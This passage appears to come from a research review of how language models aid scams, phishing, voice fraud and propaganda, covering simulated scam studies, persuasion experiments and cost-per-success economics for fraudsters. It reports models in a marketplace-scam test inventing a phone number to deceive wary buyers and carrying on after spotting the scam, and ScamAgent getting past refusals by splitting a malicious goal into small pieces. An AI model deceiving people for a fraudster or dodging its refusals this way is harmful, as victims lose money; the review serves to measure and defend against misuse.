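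Safeguards can also hide growth in ability between model generations. When requests came with innocent pretexts, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.03 on actionability and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, averaged 1.45. The newer model probably refused more often or held back more, rather than having become worse at writing a dating profile. If developers improve capability and safeguards together, as OpenAI did for hacking with GPT-6 Astra, a test like this could show no trend even while the underlying ability grows quickly.

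Some details in the full paper do suggest that capability affected the scores. Very few responses scored 5 or 6, which Mai and colleagues attribute to such tasks being beyond the models of the time. The small uncensored Llama also averaged 2.85 on information access, below the 3.11 of Mistral Medium, an ordinary model. The Llama model may have complied with requests but lacked the information to answer them as well.

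The finding on reasoning is also less clear than the summary implies. Among the six models that could reason at length, responses with more reasoning tended to give more help. But the reasoning may not have made the models more useful to fraudsters, since a model may need less reasoning to refuse than to answer. The web-search result comes from comparing OpenAI's o4-mini with a search-enabled version, which scored slightly lower. The researchers acknowledge that this version may have had extra safeguards.

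Testers could help separate the two explanations by giving the same prompts to helpful-only versions of small and large models, and of older and newer ones. With few refusals left, the average score would be close to q. If that score rose with size or from one generation to the next, capability would matter after all. The gap between each helpful-only version and the released one would show how much the safeguards contribute. The two uncensored models can't settle this because both are small (8 and 24 billion parameters), and nobody tested a large model with its refusals removed.

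*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) comes closer to an answer by testing romance scams in a simulated online environment. It found that frontier models' safeguards held up and that very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams independently, but medium-sized open models complied and were capable enough. Low capability therefore limits misuse of the smallest models, though this protection will weaken as they improve.

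### Scams between two models

Testing a model on a simulated target avoids deceiving real people and makes thousands of conversations affordable, but the results depend heavily on how gullible the target is.

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, each limited to ten turns. The scams succeeded about 4–5% of the time. The victim recognised the scam in roughly a third of the conversations, and most of the rest ran out of turns or ended because a model's safeguards intervened. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models, which kept refusing at the first turn. Including them would have lowered the success rate without showing how well they could run a scam.

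Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, got a success rate of 61% using a different scam and more trusting victims. In this scam, a seller offers free furniture on an online marketplace, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same model playing the buyer. The instructions told the seller to get the fee but never mentioned a scam. These are the results for five of the models:

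| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |

Opus and Sonnet both rarely refused, but buyers paid Sonnet about three times as often as Opus. Comparing refusal rates alone would have missed this difference and made Kimi look slightly safer than Opus, although buyers paid Kimi about four times as often. Models also didn't reliably stop when they recognised the scam. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning and the buyer still paid.

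Squire concludes that willingness, not capability, limits what models will do. That seems right for this scam, but the scam is easy to carry out. Three of the four types of buyer needed little reassurance and paid about 90% of the time when the seller went along with the scam, while the fourth, who wanted proof of the seller's identity, paid only 21% of the time. In the median successful conversation, the buyer paid on the third turn, so success usually required little memory or ability to keep up a persona. Because each model played both roles, a high success rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

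We also can't be sure that every seller that took the money was willing to commit fraud. The instructions didn't say that the furniture didn't exist, so a model could have believed it was arranging a real delivery. The clearest deception came when wary buyers asked who they were dealing with. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of those conversations, and the buyer paid every time. GPT agreed to payment on delivery in 29 of its 30 conversations with wary buyers. Its reasoning was encrypted, so we can't tell whether it chose not to cheat them or tried and failed to persuade them.

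Frontier safeguards worked against romance scams in *Cheap Date?*, but they evidently don't stop every fraud, perhaps because a request to collect a delivery fee looks much more ordinary.

### Voice, video and moving the money

Phone scams also require listening and replying at the pace of a normal call. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that makes voice-phishing ("vishing") calls without a human operator. In a controlled experiment, its bots got sensitive information from 52% of participants. That figure is an average across four groups, each told more than the last about the risks of such calls. The researchers caution against applying it to real victims.

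The agents in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) could carry out the steps of common phone scams and try again when a victim gave them wrong information, but the researchers didn't test whether the agents could persuade anyone to cooperate. Badhe's ScamAgent keeps a memory of earlier parts of a conversation and gets around refusals by breaking a malicious goal into smaller pieces. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that studies like these mostly measure success, cost and evasion of safeguards, and don't examine whether listeners find the voices authentic. ViKing's results are also from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current voice models can do.

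None of these experiments includes video, although real scams already use it. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 recent insiders, and at least three-quarters described synthetic faces or voices, for example in short video calls meant to convince the victim that the scammer is the person in the photos. The UK institute's evaluation covers only text, so a model that scores low on it could still be part of an effective scam if the operator uses other software for the calls.

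The studies also leave out most of the work before and after the conversation. Squire's test starts with the buyer's first message and ends with the payment, so the model never has to create a convincing account or move the money. In romance-baiting operations, senior staff run the fake investment platforms, launder the proceeds and handle the final conversation with the victim. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they wouldn't trust that conversation to automation, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. Their reluctance may not protect victims much, because a model could spend months building trust and then hand over to a person.

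Banks have trouble catching the payment because the victim makes it personally. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that the password, device and timing can therefore all look normal. It also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams 12% of the time in 2023.

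## Is AI-written propaganda as persuasive as human propaganda?

An influence operation can succeed without anyone clicking a link or sending money, so researchers who study AI propaganda mostly measure whether it changes people's opinions. By that measure, models have been close to human propagandists since GPT-3, and in text conversations recent models have been more persuasive than champion debaters. How much this matters outside a survey is far less certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants.

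### GPT-3 against real covert propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 experiment comparing articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The team took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. Each had a main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the claim, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the team discarded only those that were too short or too long.

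They then surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first rated the claims on four of the topics without reading anything, and these ratings served as the control. Each person then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
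| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt and the best article per topic | 52.7% |

Articles GPT-3 wrote without human help raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original human-written propaganda. Two kinds of human help each closed most of that gap. In one, a person read all 18 GPT-3 articles and removed the two that never made the intended claim. In the other, the researchers stated the claim clearly in the prompt and corrected the English in the sample articles. In both cases, the remaining difference from the original propaganda could easily be due to chance.

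The last row probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness. The "best" article was the one that scored highest in the survey, and the highest of three noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. A propagandist would have to choose an article before seeing any results. The originals weren't selected this way, since there was only one per topic.

The human-written originals contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 39% of readers found them trustworthy. They are a realistic benchmark because propagandists published them, but matching them is easier than matching a skilled writer.

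### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation that adopted AI partway through. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with a chosen slant. The change is easy to date because some published articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, such as a reminder to be critical of US support for the war in Ukraine.

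After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of topics. To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers tested 20 of its articles about the war, half from before the switch and half from after, on 880 Americans. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

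Writers at other outlets wrote most of the older articles, so the comparison was between GPT-3 and professional partisan media. However, the operators changed their sources when they changed their method, and ten articles per period is a small sample. The survey participants also weren't the site's readers.

Average persuasiveness may not have mattered much to this operation. Its biggest successes were about a dozen invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated on social media. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles mainly served to make the site look genuine.

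### How researchers measure attitude change

Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed with a claim. Most later experiments ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and look at how far the average moves. Typically, participants rate a statement, read a message or talk to a chatbot, and rate the statement again. A control group does the same with something irrelevant, such as a text about coral reefs. The effect is

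(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose people's average support for a new tax rises from 40 to 52 after they read an article in favour of it. In the control group, it rises from 40 to 43, perhaps because being asked twice made people think about the tax. The article's effect is then 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should start at about the same level, so the researchers can also reasonably compare only the final ratings (52 − 43 = 9).

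A 9-point effect is an average, so everyone might have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten by 90. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. We can't compare it directly with the 19 points in the GPT-3 experiment, which is a difference in the share of people who agreed. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 contributes only a 10-point change to the average but counts as a full convert in the share.

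OpenAI and Google have also tested how persuasive their models are, but academic experiments have done more to separate the causes of persuasiveness.

### Does persuasiveness grow with the model?

Once a model can write competently, making it larger hardly seems to make its short written messages more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. A model of average size shifted opinions by 5.8 points. The shift grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count (its number of adjustable values), so a model ten times as large shifted opinions by about 2.9 points more (1.26 × ln 10).

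Most of the larger models' gain in persuasiveness seems to have come from small models failing at the task. Some wrote incoherently, drifted off topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer clearly predicted persuasiveness. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, and they weren't significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the researchers' own. A test based on one 200-word message may therefore be close to saturation.

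AI persuasion has more room for improvement in conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them. The experiments tested several possible sources of persuasiveness, so they are the best evidence so far on what makes chatbots more persuasive.

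| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| 10 times the training compute | 1.6 |
| 100 times the training compute | 3.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

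The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differ in their post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned from a huge body of text. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 3.5 points would take about 160 times the compute (10^(3.5/1.59)). Two versions of a model with the same name can therefore differ more in persuasiveness than two models of very different sizes.

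Size predicts persuasiveness even less well among commercial models. When the researchers gave open models identical post-training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.3 points, with a range from −1.2 to 1.9. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger. A developer therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness from the compute used to train it, and has to test each version, including updates.

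Users can also make a model more persuasive after its release, and a pre-release test of the unmodified model would miss this gain. In one study, researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Their chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly as much as the older GPT-4o.

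Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. But many of the claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive, because a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one with the ordinary instructions. They look like a side effect of packing so many claims into a conversation.

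Personalisation helped much less here than it does in phishing. A plausible reason is that personal details make a phishing email seem to come from someone who knows the recipient, while a good argument for a tax is much the same whoever reads it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader or from conversation. The conversation result conflicts with the larger British experiments. Argyle and Busby's team used controversial American issues, on which people may be harder to persuade in any format.

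Opinions about presidential candidates are hard to move. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and they later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. One of the researchers, David Rand, told Scientific American that the chatbot shifted people's preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which he considered substantially more than a typical campaign ad achieves. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to PsyPost.

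Facts mattered in these experiments too. PsyPost reports that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they couldn't use facts and evidence. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the study, models in all three countries made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates.

### How models compare with ordinary and expert persuaders

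Older research found little difference between AI and human persuaders. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing intentions. By February 2026, the evidence had shifted in AI's favour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, concluded that AI content was at least as persuasive as content from non-experts and could match experts in static text. In one experiment on trivia questions, talking to a model changed people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for talking to another person.

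A more recent experiment suggests that AI's advantage over ordinary writers depends on how well those people write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write a paragraph about a political issue and to list their reasons as bullet points, as reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. A model turned the bullet points into a second paragraph, which the writer could edit. In June 2026, 7,996 other people read paragraphs of both kinds without knowing which were which. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than the paragraphs people wrote themselves.

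The researchers had picked pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer either a lot or very little. The AI advantage was 2.9 points when the impression had changed a lot, but was not significant when it had changed little. In their main study, readers' impressions changed more when the person's own writing was weaker, so much of the benefit may go to poor writers. The comparison also slightly favours AI because the researchers left out cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph.

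With AI assistance, writers also seemed much more likely to be native English speakers and better educated, which may matter more to a foreign influence operation. Errors like those in the Iranian and Russian articles from the GPT-3 experiment can expose a writer posing as an American, and a model removes them.

The strongest evidence comparing models with human experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain discussed political issues by text with either a leading model or a human persuader. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

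| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Many of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

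The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7).

This limit matters for fake personas. An account claiming to belong to a retired teacher will make people suspicious if it instantly replies with 300 words of statistics. An operator who wants the model to pass as a person would have to slow it down, and it would then lose its lead over the debaters. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion, a level few propagandists can reach. A chatbot that people know is AI can reply at full speed.

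### Do AI labels protect readers?

Labels that identify content as AI-generated, which several proposed laws would require, seem to do little to reduce persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. Because every participant read a message, this figure may include some change that would have happened without one, but the comparison between labels doesn't depend on it.

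The message with the AI label was 0.1 points more persuasive than the one with no label, with a range from −1.7 to 2.0. This is fairly good evidence that such a label removes at most about a fifth of the effect. But the experiment used policies on which few people had firm views, and its label described the AI as an expert, which may have made the message more convincing.

People still give some weight to a message's source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people believed it was politically biased. A label that reveals who is behind a message, such as a foreign government, might therefore work better than one that reveals only that AI wrote it, though neither experiment tested this.

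### From surveys to real influence

The main objection to all these results is that survey participants read attentively because it's their job. In the experiments with debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling a feed may look at a post for two seconds and then see one that argues the opposite. Bengio and colleagues add that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little evidence that people had widely shared the content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, although that figure can't include AI text that nobody recognised.

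Reach matters at least as much as persuasiveness. If an operation held a full conversation with 1% of a country's voters and shifted each of them by 12.9 points, average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.13 points (0.01 × 12.9). Doubling the operation's reach would have the same effect as doubling the model's persuasiveness.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 conversation experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A campaign trying to influence an election would therefore do best to reach people shortly before the vote or to contact them repeatedly. None of these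 experiments shows how much repeated conversations would add.

There are some good replies to the objection. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but they continued for seven on average. But they had signed up for a paid survey, so this shows that people can find such a conversation engaging once they have started it, not that they would start one. The traces of persuasion left after ten months are also hard to explain if participants were just telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

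People also act on what the models tell them. In the last of the experiments against human experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who did so by 13 percentage points in one experiment and by 20 in another. These actions took little money or effort, and the participants were again people in a paid survey.

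The petition experiments also cast doubt on attitude change as a measure of influence. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between how much the conversations changed people's opinions of a petition and how many signatures they produced was 0.05, although with so few data points the true figure could be as high as about 0.5. The comparison of strategies provides stronger evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, with a gain of 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the techniques.

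Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An influence operation that tries to get sympathisers to a protest could therefore succeed without changing anyone's mind, and a test that measures only attitudes would not detect this effect.

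## How do lower cost and higher volume change the harm?

A language model can increase fraud without being any better at deceiving people than a human fraudster, because it may make attempts cheap enough to be worth sending. For a criminal who wants money, the expected return per target is

p × v − c,

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the amount taken when it does, and c is the cost of the attempt. Multiplying by the number of targets, N, gives the expected return on the campaign.

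A hypothetical scam works on 2% of people and takes $100 from each victim. If each attempt costs $5 in labour, the scammer loses an average of $3 per target (0.02 × $100 − $5) and has no reason to run it. If a model does the same work for $0.05, the scammer gains an average of $1.95 per target, or $1.95 million from a million targets. 20,000 people then lose a total of $2 million, even though the messages are no more persuasive than before.

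Lower costs can also make less successful scams profitable. The scammer breaks even when p = c / v, which is 5% at the higher cost and 0.05% at the lower one. At the lower cost, a model that fooled only 0.2% of people, a tenth as many as before, would still earn the scammer an average of 15 cents per target. If we compared only success rates, this model would look ineffective.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a similar formula for attacks on software, but subtracts a one-off cost for finding a flaw and building the attack. Scammers have one-off costs too. If F is the cost of setting up the campaign, the return is N × (p × v − c) − F, and the scammer needs more than F / (p × v − c) targets to make a profit.

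### An estimate for phishing

Heiding and colleagues applied this reasoning to their 2024 trial, in which AI-written emails and the experts' email tied. They took the chance of a click from the trial but found no credible estimate of the chance that a click leads to a payment. They instead used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. They assumed that each success brings in $136, based on an industry estimate.

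Each AI email cost four cents for computing and one cent for web domains, which phishers must keep replacing because spam filters block overused ones. The researchers also counted one minute of the phisher's time per AI email and 30 minutes per expert email. They valued this time at what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job, using a US wage of $34.55 an hour or, in the journal version, the global average of $2.25. The table gives hourly profit after subtracting that wage.

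| Clicks that lead to payment | Expert, US wage | AI, US wage | Expert, global wage | AI, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

At the middle rate, an email brings in about $1.72 if AI writes it and $1.73 if an expert does. Nearly all of the difference in profit comes from sending 60 emails an hour with AI instead of two. So the paper's headline figure, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, can't come from higher earnings per email.

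But the comparison overstates the cost of the human-written email, because the experts used a single template and didn't spend 30 minutes on each recipient. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that one template wouldn't suit a large and varied audience. But they also counted 15 minutes per recipient for the generic email, which led them to conclude that ordinary phishing usually loses money. A phisher who sent the same generic email to thousands of people would spend little more than the one cent for domains and, at the middle rate, earn about 36 cents per recipient. The AI emails would still earn more, about $1.63 after all running costs, but generic phishing would already be profitable.

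Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the AI tool also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. At the global wage, the phisher would break even at 2,832 targets with the high conversion rate, 9,878 with the middle rate ($16,120 / $1.63) and 45,860 with the low rate. In the 2024 version, they used the average Russian wage of $5.47 and got higher figures (2,859, 10,213 and 54,123, respectively).

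Both versions also give around 5,000 as the audience size at which AI becomes more profitable than an expert, whatever the conversion rate. The hourly profits in the journal version put it closer to 16,000, because replacing an expert on the lower wage saves less. Automation is worth least to criminals who already have very cheap labour, such as the scam compounds that use trafficked workers.

These break-even figures depend heavily on the 54% click rate, which came from volunteers who were expecting emails. With the 10% rate from the Braunschweig trial, the phisher would need about 66,000 targets to break even at the middle conversion rate. At the low conversion rate, the phisher would lose a fraction of a cent on each email, so no audience would be large enough. The analysis also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which Heiding and colleagues acknowledge probably makes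 phishing look more profitable than it is. But $136 may be too low for some frauds. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures that people filed over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025 and reported losses of more than $893 million. This averages about $40,000 per complaint, although people who lose small amounts are probably less likely to complain.

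The price of four cents per email dates from 2024, and the journal version repeats it. Czybik and colleagues give a 2026 figure of about three cents. They generated 4,010 emails for roughly $120, spending $20 on web searches and $100 on renting a graphics card for 50 hours. That is the cost of running small models, so we can't infer from it how the price of commercial models has changed.

For phishing emails, however, the exact price of the AI no longer matters much. At the middle conversion rate, making the AI free would lower the break-even audience from 9,878 to about 9,600, and making it ten times as expensive would raise it to about 12,700. The big saving came from replacing half an hour of human work, so further price cuts would add little. The cost of building the tool matters more. A phisher who could buy a ready-made one for $1,600 would break even at about 1,000 targets.

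### Cost per success

The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. An attacker must earn at least that much from each success to break even. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* used this kind of calculation for the 2023 trial.

In Braunschweig, the human writer's emails got more than twice the click rate of the software's, but each click took about 29 minutes of work. At the two wages above, that is $1.09 or $16.80 per click, compared with about 30 cents for the software. An attacker who wants the most clicks for the money would choose the software.

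Low costs also encourage attackers to tailor their messages. Francia and colleagues describe attackers as weighing the cost of tailoring against its expected return. In Braunschweig, tailoring raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points among comparable people and cost about $3 per 100 emails. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a $136 payment, each click is worth $3.20, so the extra clicks from 100 emails would bring in about $14.

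Phone calls cost more than emails but still very little. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* estimates that an attacker using the ViKing system would pay $0.39 per call at 2024 prices, mostly for the synthetic voice. Getting one person to give away sensitive information would cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much people knew about the risk. Warning people therefore roughly doubled the attacker's cost per success, but that cost was still very low.

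### Propaganda and the price of attention

Propagandists usually aren't trying to take money from their audience, so it is easier to compare their methods by cost per person persuaded:

(a + c) / s,

where a is the cost of getting one person's attention, c is the cost of producing what that person reads, and s is the share of those people who change their minds.

Models mostly reduce c. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses reports of pay and quotas at Russian propaganda operations to estimate that a social media post written by a person costs about $0.44 on average. A post written by a model costs about a cent or less. If a person checks every post, the saving is at most about 70%. A model can save money even when most of its posts are unusable, because rejecting a bad post takes less time than writing a good one. If checking is five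 times as fast as writing, the operator saves money as long as more than about one post in five is usable. These figures exclude the cost of running fake accounts and distributing the posts, which Musser notes may be higher.

To measure the cost of attention, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought Meta ads inviting people to talk to a political chatbot (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, so each cost $3.63 in advertising and about $0.05 for the model. In their survey experiment, support for a policy on immigrants' college fees was still about five percentage points higher roughly a month after a conversation. If the effect were the same for people recruited through ads, each person persuaded would cost $74 ($3.68 / 0.05). A free model would reduce that only to $73, while a model twice as persuasive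 would halve it.

Paying people to talk to the chatbot reduced the estimated cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting them through the survey site Prolific reduced it to $48. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with $100 for ordinary video ads, but their assumptions strongly favour the chatbot. They assumed that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and that the chatbot keeps all of its effect. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded.

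The chatbot would also run short of willing people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the offer to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them, and Prolific has only around 110,000 active US users. An operator with fake accounts could avoid this problem by replying to people who are already arguing online. The main cost would then be creating accounts and replacing those that platforms ban.

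### What else can limit volume

So far, N has been whatever the attacker chooses, but several things can stop a campaign from growing even when writing is nearly free.

Spam filters can limit how much an attacker gains from AI. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a mathematical model of an attacker who emails people in one organisation. Each extra message raises both the chance that someone clicks and the chance of detection. Without AI, the attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. With AI that writes as well as a human spear phisher, the attacker needs nine messages for a chance of about 84%. A filter that catches a quarter of the messages brings the chance back to 28%, and the attacker then does best by sending two.

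Real filters may be better or worse than that. The commercial filter in Braunschweig missed almost everything, but in tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails. Screening 1,000 emails with a language model cost $3 to $9. If a filter blocked 97% of the AI emails in the group's economic analysis, revenue per email would fall from $1.72 to about five cents, less than the email costs to send. Claude flagged no legitimate emails, but the test included only 18, so its false-alarm rate could still be too high for everyday use.

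Bans by AI companies may not limit the writing of scams and propaganda much. Musser found that monitoring adds little to a propagandist's costs when open models are available. Bans by email providers and social media platforms are harder to avoid, because a fraudster with an open model still needs accounts to send messages from.

Attackers can also run out of suitable victims. Czybik and colleagues found public information about only 52% of the university's employees, so their software couldn't tailor emails to the rest. Heiding and colleagues warn that the high profits may not last, because people may become more suspicious if many criminals send them such emails.

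Finally, criminals have to move the money without getting caught. Suppose a phisher's emails give access to 20,000 bank accounts a month, but the people who launder the money can handle only 2,000. Sending ten times as many emails wouldn't increase the amount stolen, except perhaps by letting the phisher pick richer victims.

Sundriyal and colleagues searched about 373,000 posts and comments on Dread, a darknet forum, for signs of AI use at each stage of fraud. Of the 1,102 that mentioned AI, 682 were in the hacking community, three were in the community about exploiting banks and five were in the one about money laundering. If AI had come up equally often in every community, the banking one would have had about 19 and the laundering one about 33. Posts about laundering also drew the most replies, which the researchers attribute to its complexity. These results suggest that AI has done little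 to make laundering easier, although people may not discuss their best methods on a forum.

### Which limit binds?

We could learn which limit matters most by watching what happens as models become cheaper or better.

| Main limit | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Attempts, victims and total losses all rise |
| Spam filters | Criminals send more messages, but about the same number reach inboxes |
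| Accounts and domains | Prices for usable accounts rise, and waves of bans cut the number of messages |
| Supply of victims | Each person receives more attempts, but fewer succeed and losses stay flat |
| Laundering | Stolen logins get cheaper, launderers charge more, and arrests of launderers reduce losses |

Email providers, platforms and banks each hold part of this data, so they would have to combine it to tell these cases apart.

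Evidence from criminal forums suggests that AI's effect varies by type of scheme. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that AI had mainly affected schemes that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and manipulation of search results, along with some romance scams. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because a small saving per attempt matters most when each attempt earns very little. The paper found little disruption elsewhere, and describes administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a key barrier to growth.

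The release of a capable open-weight model would be a useful natural experiment because it lowers the cost of writing almost immediately without changing filters or banks. It would be especially informative if the model wrote well in a language that earlier models handled badly. If fraud losses then rose among speakers of that language but not among others, the cost of writing had probably been limiting fraud.

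## What do system cards say about phishing, scams and persuasion?

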